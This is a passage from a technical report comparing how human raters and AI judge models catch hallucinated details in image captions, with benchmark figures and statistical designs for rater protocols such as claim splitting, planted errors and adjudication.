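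Models were even worse at locating the exact mistake. When told that a sentence contained an error and asked to mark it, the best model, the larger version of Llama 4, located only 24.2% of the wrong passages on average. The researchers did not test GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro on this task.

#### Models and people on the same captions

FOIL-COCO allows a rough comparison with people. If a judge's suspicion follows the bell curves from the first section, then

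AUROC = 100 × Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The average FOIL-COCO rater had a sensitivity of about 2.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 96. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 on the same dataset, almost as high. Other automatic methods also do well there. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, a survey from 2025, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara list one metric that reaches 97.3% accuracy on FOIL-COCO using a VLM and human captions.

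But GPT-5-mini scored only 69.7 on GPT-4o's sentences, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.7. So performance on swapped nouns is a poor guide to how well models find natural errors, and probably to how well people find them too. HalDec-Bench can't provide an equivalent figure for people, because it treats the human labels as the correct answers.

A checker with a fairly good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose Gemini-3-Pro checks 1,000 of GPT-4o's sentences, 82 of which are wrong. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that catches 60% of the errors would flag about 49 wrong sentences and 150 correct ones, so three out of four flags would be mistaken.

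### Judge models and planted errors

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 600 questions and requests about images. It then rewrote its answers to include errors, such as changing strawberries to raspberries or adding a red shopping bag to a rainy street scene. People compared the two versions, with the changed words highlighted, and decided whether the change should lower the score. This produced 1,253 flawed answers and 473 with harmless changes.

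Some of the flaws make an answer vaguer or leave out a detail, which isn't hallucination. Still, changes to visible details were among the hardest flaws for the judges to detect when they scored one answer at a time.

The table shows how often a flaw did not affect the verdict. The last column gives the share of harmless changes that affected the verdict.

| Judge's task | Flaws with no effect, lowest and highest of four models | Harmless changes with an effect, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
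|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | 32–44% | 57% |
| Score one answer on several criteria | 25–33% | 64% |
| Choose between the two versions | 13–23% | 85% |
| Choose on several criteria | 12–16% | 87% |
| Score an answer with the correct one as a reference | 15–22% | 83% |

Comparing two answers produced the fewest misses, and Khan and colleagues conclude that it is the most reliable method. The last column makes this result less impressive. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored single answers, a flaw changed the score 68% of the time and a harmless edit 57%, so many of the apparent detections could be reactions to any change in wording.

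For comparisons, the two rates are almost the same, 87% and 85%. The published figures don't show which version the judge chose when the change was harmless. If it usually chose the original, its success with the flawed answers may come more from favoring the original wording than from detecting errors. Some of the "harmless" changes may also be real errors that the people missed, which would make the judge look less reliable than it is.

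More computing effort did not reliably help the judges. When they compared answers, more reasoning generally made them miss more flaws. They identified only slightly more errors in their written explanations than in their verdicts, so they rarely identified a flaw without penalising it, although this happened more often when they gave single scores.

The study doesn't measure how often people detect hallucinations, because its annotators saw the changed words highlighted. It also doesn't show how well the newest judges would do, because developers have released stronger models since it was done.

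### A model can lose points for being right

A test that uses human labels as the standard can show that an automatic checker is worse than people at finding errors, but not that it is better, because any error that people missed and the checker finds is counted as a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and raters flag 80 of them and nothing else. A perfect checker flags all 100, but 20 of its flags are counted as mistakes, so its precision is 80%. A checker that copies the raters, including their misses, gets a perfect score.

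How much overlooked errors affect a judge's score depends on the measure. A perfect judge's AUROC is 100 × (1 − m/2), where m is the share of sentences labelled correct that are really wrong. In this example, m is 20 out of 920, so the perfect judge still scores 98.9. Overlooked errors therefore can't explain why Gemini-3-Pro averages only 79.8 on HalDec-Bench, let alone why it scores 54.2 on sentences it wrote.

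Precision falls far more, especially when the model writing the descriptions is strong. If annotators marked 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences as wrong and missed errors in another 3%, a perfect judge would have a measured precision of 68%. A very good judge could therefore look mediocre in a paper that reports precision or F1 for such a model.

The bias can also go the other way, because a model that overlooks the same errors as the raters gets credit for its misses. This happened with InternVL2.5-26B on the version of POPE with randomly chosen objects. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, the model's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111. It had therefore answered "yes" for at least 51 of the roughly 140 absent objects that the original annotators had wrongly marked as present.

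Treating people's labels as perfect can be misleading. The original POPE labels would score 100% on a test that used them as the standard, but against the same corrected standard they have a precision of about 89% and a recall of about 98%, which gives an F1 of 93.3%. Three of the 17 models scored higher, the best with 94.2%. Comparing the labels with the models isn't fair, because POPE used the original labels to choose the questions, and the annotators had labelled whole images instead of answering questions.

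### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would treat raters and models alike and leave the decision to a third party:

1. Raters and the model check the same descriptions separately, without seeing each other's marks.
2. The researchers collect every passage that either side flagged and remove any sign of who flagged it.
3. Several adjudicators judge each passage, with the image at full resolution, a zoom tool and no time limit. They can also decide that the image doesn't settle the question.
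4. The adjudicators also check a random sample of text that nobody flagged, to look for errors that both sides missed.

In an invented example, adjudicators confirm 60 errors that raters found and 50 that the model found, including 40 that both found. The model also flags 10 correct passages. Of the model's 60 flags, 40 (67%) are right if the raters' marks are the standard, and 50 (83%) are right if the adjudicators' decisions are.

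The overlap also provides an estimate of the detection rates. The raters found 40 of the 50 errors that the model found, which suggests that they detect about 80% of all errors. The model found 40 of the raters' 60, which suggests a rate of about 67%. These estimates assume that the raters and the model find errors independently. If some errors are hard for both to find, both estimates are too high, which is why the random sample in the last step is necessary.

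*RePOPE* comes closest to this among the studies here, because two people rechecked every answer, whether or not the models had disputed it. But it tested questions about objects rather than descriptions, and did not measure how well raters find errors under normal working conditions. Saito and colleagues rechecked the sentences that annotators had flagged, and a small random sample. They could also have made their benchmark fairer to models by rechecking the sentences that only the judge models considered wrong.

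### Where people and models go wrong

Similar-looking objects mislead both people and models. COCO's annotators accepted scooters as motorcycles, and models often repeated such mistakes, some more than others. The more cautious InternVL2.5-78B had only 21 more false "yes" answers after the labels were corrected, compared with 51 more for a smaller model in the same family. When a rater and a model agree that an object is present, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence if the picture contains something similar.

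The difference between people and automatic checks is clearer in counting. In the experiment by Chapus and colleagues, people who took their time counted far more accurately than the best models. Raters lose this advantage if they only glance at a crowd. Number errors were also a weak point for the judges in HalDec-Bench.

People and models also differ on claims that require knowledge. Some evidence comes from SHROOM-Visions, the competition that Vázquez and colleagues organised with SHEEP's data. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) describe an entry that combined five judge models and came first in three of the four languages. They found that raters had marked some true statements as hallucinations, such as correctly inferred places that aren't named in the image. A model may recognise the place, but the raters could still be right to mark the statement,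 because SHEEP's definition requires the image to support it.

The five judge models' flags partly matched the raters' marks. The table shows the average number of raters, out of three, who marked a character of text, grouped by how many of the models flagged it.

| Models that flagged the character | Raters who marked it, out of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.21 |
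| 4 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.07 |

Even where all five models flagged the same text, the raters left it unmarked in almost a third of their judgements. Some of these are probably hallucinations that the raters missed. About 45% of all the raters' marks were on text that no model had flagged, but not all of these are necessarily misses by the models, because the raters often disagreed with each other. In each language, 80% to 86% of the characters marked by any rater were marked by only one of the three. Ehsan's team also trained four of the five models on the raters' labels, so those models may have learned some of the raters' habits, including what they tend to overlook.

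Expectations can mislead both people and models, but SHEEP includes images that are especially hard for models. Some come from a collection of objects with unusual properties, such as a cat with three legs. In one example, a VLM incorrectly described all four legs as visible. Raters will easily catch this error if they count the legs, but may miss it if they assume the cat has four.

People can miss errors because they are tired or because a long run of correct sentences has made them more cautious. Neither affects a model that judges each sentence separately, as in HalDec-Bench. But if the model scores sentences from its own model family too highly or misjudges which way people are facing, running it again on the same sentences won't help much, because these weaknesses persist. Averaging two different models' scores did help in most of Saito's tests, which suggests that different models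 miss partly different errors.

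## Ways to make raters catch more

A project can change what raters see, what they have to record, or how it combines their answers. Each change addresses a particular way that raters miss errors but also has a drawback.

| Change to the task | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about one claim at a time | Raters skip claims | Many more judgements |
| Show reference captions and object lists | Raters overlook part of the image | Requires labelled images, and passes on mistakes in the labels |
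| Show a box or crop for each claim | Raters can't find the detail | Wrong boxes mislead |
| Let a model mark suspected errors | Raters accept plausible claims | Raters may neglect the unmarked text |
| Plant errors and tell raters which ones they missed | Raters become too cautious | Preparation and extra reading |
| Combine several raters | One rater misses what another sees | Repeated work and more false alarms |

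### One claim at a time

A project can ask raters about each claim separately rather than show them the whole description. For a paragraph about a kitchen, the questions might include "Is the mug blue?" and "Is there a spoon next to the bowl?" This keeps raters from skipping a claim, though they can still answer carelessly.

In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) showed three people the same errors in full captions and in short sentences such as "There is a sofa in the image." Each error changed one object, attribute or relation in a true caption, for instance "sofa" to "chair". The raters chose between the true and false versions and were right about 94% of the time in both forms. They agreed with each other more on the short sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.77 for full captions.

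Splitting may still help, because the test removed the problem it is meant to solve. When two captions differ in only one word, people can see what to check. The result suggests that the surrounding text does little harm once people know where to look.

Other evidence measures how much raters agree with each other, not how many errors they catch. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people judge how well AI-generated images matched their prompts, using four rating forms. The table shows agreement between raters (alpha), averaged over the image models or pairs of models.

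| Rating form | Prompts written to test particular skills | Prompts from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about single details | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Marking words | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| One overall rating | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Choosing between two images | 0.49 | 0.45 |

*VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) instead found slightly higher agreement on whole texts than on single claims. Seven annotators rated 30 image-text pairs and the 460 claims in them. Their agreement, measured with a weighted form of kappa, was 0.60 for whole texts and 0.56 for single claims. The two ratings used different scales and the sample was small, so this is weak evidence that raters agree more on whole texts.

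The best figures for how often people catch errors in single claims come from tables, not images. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers emissions tables from company reports, each with one value "according to the AI" that the researchers had actually prepared. Workers caught 82% of misread digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that could be recognised only by understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. Asking about each claim separately makes raters consider it, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

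Half of the workers also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would keep the requirement, even though these workers missed more errors. Where catching errors matters more than overall accuracy, raters should be able to flag a claim without fixing it.

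Another option is to let a model do the rewriting. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained people first labeled details of a video that are easy to miss, such as slight camera shake. A model drafted a description from these labels, the people wrote down what was wrong or missing, and the model revised the text. The team reports better accuracy and efficiency than when people edit captions by hand, presumably because people can focus on checking. Raters still had to explain how to fix each mistake, so this removes only part of their work.

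Splitting detailed descriptions into separate claims takes a lot of work. For *CAPEval* (2026), annotators turned detailed human captions of 300 images into 14,965 yes-or-no questions, about 50 per image. Paid annotators in *DreamRealm* (2026) judged whether an image supported a given response, and got through 500 responses an hour. At that pace, a rater would need six minutes to answer 50 questions, but the 7.2 seconds this allows for each is too short for some tasks, such as counting a crowd. A model can reduce the work of splitting. Roy's annotators judged 93% of the claims that GPT-5.6 Sol produced to be clear and properly separated, though this doesn't show that it included every claim in the text.

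Splitting sentences into single claims also makes errors a smaller share of what raters check. If 6.5% of sentences are wrong, as with GPT-5, and each sentence contains four claims, with one false claim in each wrong sentence, only 1.6% of the claims are false. The low-prevalence effect could then cancel part of the gain from splitting. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, a rater would also wrongly reject one or two of every 50 correct claims.

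The order of the steps may also matter. In *VCap* (2026), annotators compare each claim with the image, zooming in where necessary, and reach a verdict before they consult the caption. That way, a fluent caption can't make the claim seem more plausible. The precaution is sensible, but the protocol doesn't measure its effect.

### Reference captions, object lists and boxes

Raters can also be given written information about what an image contains. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an automated examiner questioned VLMs about images over several turns, and crowd workers then marked the wrong parts of the answers. Beside each image, the workers saw several captions and a list of objects with their locations. They were instructed to check every sentence for errors in the objects, their number, attributes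 and relations, and any visible text.

An object list should help most with invented objects. If a description mentions a spoon but the list includes only a bowl, a mug and a cat, the rater has a reason to search for the spoon. If the description gets the mug's colour wrong, the rater can use the mug's listed location to find it, but still has to judge the colour unless a caption mentions it.

Of the errors that Li's annotators marked, 62% were invented objects, 20% were wrong attributes and 15% were wrong relations, which fits this expectation. But the examiner deliberately asked about absent things, such as the colour of a cat that wasn't there, which would produce many invented objects anyway. All the annotators had the references, so we can't tell from this study whether having them helped people detect more errors.

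Raters can raise false alarms when they check descriptions against an incomplete reference list. COCO's labels, for example, leave out some visible objects, so a rater who treats them as complete will reject a correct mention of an unlabelled chair. The problem is worse if researchers then use the raters' marks to test an automatic check that relies on the same lists, because both can make the same mistake and their agreement can look like confirmation.

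In *BetterCheck* (2025), a study of descriptions of driving scenes, annotators judged each sentence against the image and, in a separate step, saw the sentences together with the dataset's object labels. Agreement on the image judgments ranged from 50% to 80%, depending on the set of captions. Separating the steps lets researchers find the verdicts that change when annotators see the labels, and check those more closely.

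A box or an enlarged crop can show the rater where to look for each claim. In a small study in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), people judged that 72.8% of a model's highlighted regions matched the description. On a five-point scale, they rated the correct highlights 3.81 for helpfulness and the wrong ones 2.26. These figures don't measure whether the highlights helped people catch more errors.

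*PageGuide* (2026) measured performance, but on web pages. This browser extension highlights the evidence for an answer in text or visual material. In a study with 92 users, it raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds. Checking time fell from 82 to 71 seconds for correct answers but hardly changed for incorrect ones.

That pattern makes sense, because a highlight can help a rater quickly confirm an object that is there. But an invented spoon has no correct location, and a program asked to find it may put a box around a knife. A rater who sees only the crop might then accept the knife as a spoon, or reject a real spoon that lies outside the crop. Relations and counts also need a wider view, since a crop of the cat doesn't show which side of the table it is on. VisExMEM, an automatic checker, avoids the most serious of these problems by using the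 full image as well as the boxes, and human raters should have both too.

### Errors that a model suggests

When people can't check all of the data, a model can select which items they check. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this on questions about medical images, of which GPT-4o answered about 70% correctly. People could check only 30% of the answers. A random selection contained 85 wrong answers, while a selection by GPT-4o itself contained 160. Selections by five other models contained between 149 and 170.

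The published accuracies imply about 283 wrong answers, so GPT-4o's selection included 57% of them and nobody looked at the rest. The accuracies also match those expected if people corrected every error they were shown, which real raters would not manage.

Suggestions can also help people find mistakes in labels that have already been checked by hand. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators saw four possible labels for each difficult photograph, in random order and without their sources. One label came from GPT-4o and another from an earlier human correction. On about half of the photographs, annotators accepted GPT-4o's label, alone or together with the earlier one. Hiding the sources prevents annotators from deferring to a model or a colleague, but they may still accept a label because it was suggested.

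Studies of text have directly compared people with and without suggestions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), participants looked for flaws that writers had deliberately put into misleading answers. They found 27% of the flaws unaided and 45% with a model's criticisms. The writers considered a similar share of the participants' objections valid in both cases (73% unaided, 71% with help), so the additional flaws found didn't come from accepting bad criticism.

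#### What happens to unmarked errors

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, also tested whether people stop looking at text the model has not marked, which is the main danger. Professional translators marked errors in translations, either from scratch or starting from GPT-4's marks, which they could keep, change or delete. Starting from GPT-4's marks cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per passage only from 58 to 52 seconds, because the translators ended up with more than three times as many marked errors.

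The team also put nonsense words into some translations and left them unmarked. Translators who saw GPT-4's marks on the rest of the text caught 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% for translators who saw no marks. Over-reliance on the marks would have lowered the rate.

The suggestions look less helpful when judged by the scores translators gave each passage. Translators without suggestions scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for those with suggestions. Many unaided translators therefore seem to have noticed the damage without marking it. The suggestions may have done more to encourage people to mark errors than to help them notice errors.

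The translators usually added no marks where GPT-4 had made none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 missed few errors, but the result would be the same if the translators had trusted that unmarked passages were correct. Agreement between raters can't show which explanation is right, because raters who start from the same marks will agree more even when the marks are wrong.

How much neglect a project can afford depends on how many errors the model finds. Let m be the share of errors that the model marks, and suppose that raters confirm 95% of those and catch a share u of the rest. Total detection is then

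0.95m + (1 − m)u

Suppose unaided raters catch 60% of errors. If the model marks 60% of the errors, the aid helps as long as raters still catch about 8% of the unmarked ones. But the best model Saito's team tested for locating errors found only 24% of the wrong passages. With that model, raters have to catch at least 49% of the unmarked errors to match their unaided rate. Unmarked errors are probably harder to catch than average, so even a small loss of attention could cancel the benefit.

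In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong values, while sceptical workers were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. A safer design has raters make their own marks before they see the model's. This loses most of the time the model's marks would save, but those marks can no longer draw raters' attention away from the unmarked text.

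### Planted errors with feedback

A project can add descriptions that contain known errors to the normal work and afterwards tell raters which errors they missed. This shows raters what kind of detail they overlook and makes errors more common in the descriptions they check.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the second benefit. Adding 169 sentences with planted errors to 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, of which 65 are wrong, raises the share of wrong sentences to 20%. For the rater from the first section, with a sensitivity of 2.1 and a threshold that moves 70% as far as the formula in the section on missed errors prescribes, detection rises from 56% to 72% and false alarms rise from 2.6% to 6.5%. The rater also has 17% more to read. The detection and false alarm rates are predictions, not measurements, and assume that raters can't tell planted errors from real ones.

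Feedback should focus on misses, because feedback after every answer can make people more cautious about reporting errors when errors are rare. Giving feedback only on planted errors would remind raters more often that there were errors to find.

Showing people errors may not be enough without an explanation. Beck's team started some workers with three wrong values and others with three correct ones, with no clear effect on how well they judged the next seven. The team did not test telling workers which values were wrong. People in Zouhar's study did react to individual cases. They accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a planted error that GPT-4 had apparently missed, and 73% in the document just after it.

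When an error is planted in a description to train raters, the rest of the description must be correct. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a mark elsewhere is a false alarm. *ViCrit* (2025), a test of VLMs, used detailed captions of about 200 words. A model corrected the captions, people reviewed each one, and annotators then replaced one noun phrase per caption with an incorrect one. These captions could also be used to train raters, but the human review makes each one far more expensive than an ordinary description.

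### Combining three raters

Suppose three raters work independently, and each detects 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences. All three miss an error with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one flags it 97.3% of the time. A majority flags it with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. The same formulas, with 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.9 in place of 0.3, give the false alarm rates. The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to 1,000 sentences, 65 of which are wrong.

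| A sentence counts as wrong if | Detection | False alarms | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, working alone, flags it | 70% | 10% | 46 | 94 |
| Any of the three flags it | 97% | 27% | 63 | 253 |
| At least two flag it | 78% | 2.8% | 51 | 26 |
| All three flag it | 34% | 0.1% | 22 | 1 |

Majority voting mainly removes false alarms. It adds only eight percentage points to detection and takes three times the work. Accepting a flag from any rater catches nearly every hallucination, but four out of five sentences flagged this way are correct.

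Adjudication can combine the strengths of both rules. The project sends every sentence with at least one flag to a careful adjudicator. In this example, that adds 317 judgements to the 3,000 the raters made. If the adjudicator judges 95% of these sentences correctly, the final labels include 60 of the 65 errors (92%) and about 13 false alarms (1.4% of the correct sentences). A majority vote catches fewer errors and produces more false alarms. HalDec-Bench's review rule works in a similar way to adjudication.

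Having an adjudicator recheck flagged sentences works well when errors are rare, because most sentences aren't flagged. If half the sentences were wrong, the adjudicator would have to recheck 622.

These figures assume that raters miss errors independently, but FOIL-COCO's raters tended to miss errors in the same captions. Suppose every rater misses the same 20% of errors, such as the supposedly wooden boat, and independently catches 87.5% of the rest. The average rater still catches 70% of all errors, but the chance that at least one of three raters flags a given error falls from 97% to 80%. A fourth or fifth rater would add almost nothing, and the adjudicator would never see the 20% that everyone missed.

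Raters have to check different things to reduce the number of errors they all miss. One could look only at colours and materials, and another at counts and positions. The adjudicator could also see a model's flags, since people and models seem to miss partly different errors. The adjudicator should review some unflagged sentences as well.

### Estimating a project's own miss rate

Planted errors also let a project measure how many errors its raters miss. Suppose it plants 200 and the raters catch 150. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a standard error of

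√(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031

The 95% confidence interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or 69% to 81%, so the miss rate is between 19% and 31%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many planted errors. If the 200 planted errors consist of 50 of each kind, a 75% detection rate for one kind has an interval of 63% to 87%, which is too wide to show whether raters are worse at colours than at objects. The true uncertainty is larger if a few raters judged most of the items, because each rater's habits affect many answers.

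The project can use the result to correct its error count. If adjudicators confirm 60 real errors that raters found, the estimated total is 60/0.75, or 80, with a range of about 74 to 87. About 20 errors would remain in the data. Adjudicators have to check the raters' findings before the project makes this estimate, because false alarms would inflate the total.

A rater may also flag a sentence with a planted error for a reason unrelated to that error. Having raters mark the exact words they object to reduces this problem. Zouhar and colleagues also showed each translator both the original and the damaged version, in random order, to see whether the error changed the judgement. Raters might recognise the repeated text in detailed image descriptions, so giving the two versions to different people is safer.

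#### Why planted errors must resemble real ones

The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose raters catch 85% of obvious errors and 35% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, raters catch 75% of the planted errors. If only half of the real errors are obvious, raters catch 60% of the real errors. The real miss rate is then 40%, well outside the interval of 19% to 31%. Planting more errors of the same sort would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

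Saito and colleagues warn that artificial errors can be unsuitable for studying VLMs' varied hallucinations. For example, *ViCrit*'s method changes only noun phrases, so it can't produce errors about positions or actions, such as a wrong "behind" or "holding". Zouhar's nonsense words were useful for testing attention, but they are much easier to notice than a wrong colour in fluent text.

To make planted errors more like real ones, a project can copy confirmed errors from the same VLM into corrected descriptions, keeping the same mix of kinds and the same positions in the text. If the mix still differs, the project can calculate the detection rate for each kind and weight the results by how common that kind is among real errors. Confirmed errors are probably easier to spot than those nobody has found, so even with careful copying, the estimated miss rate is more likely to be too low than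 too high.
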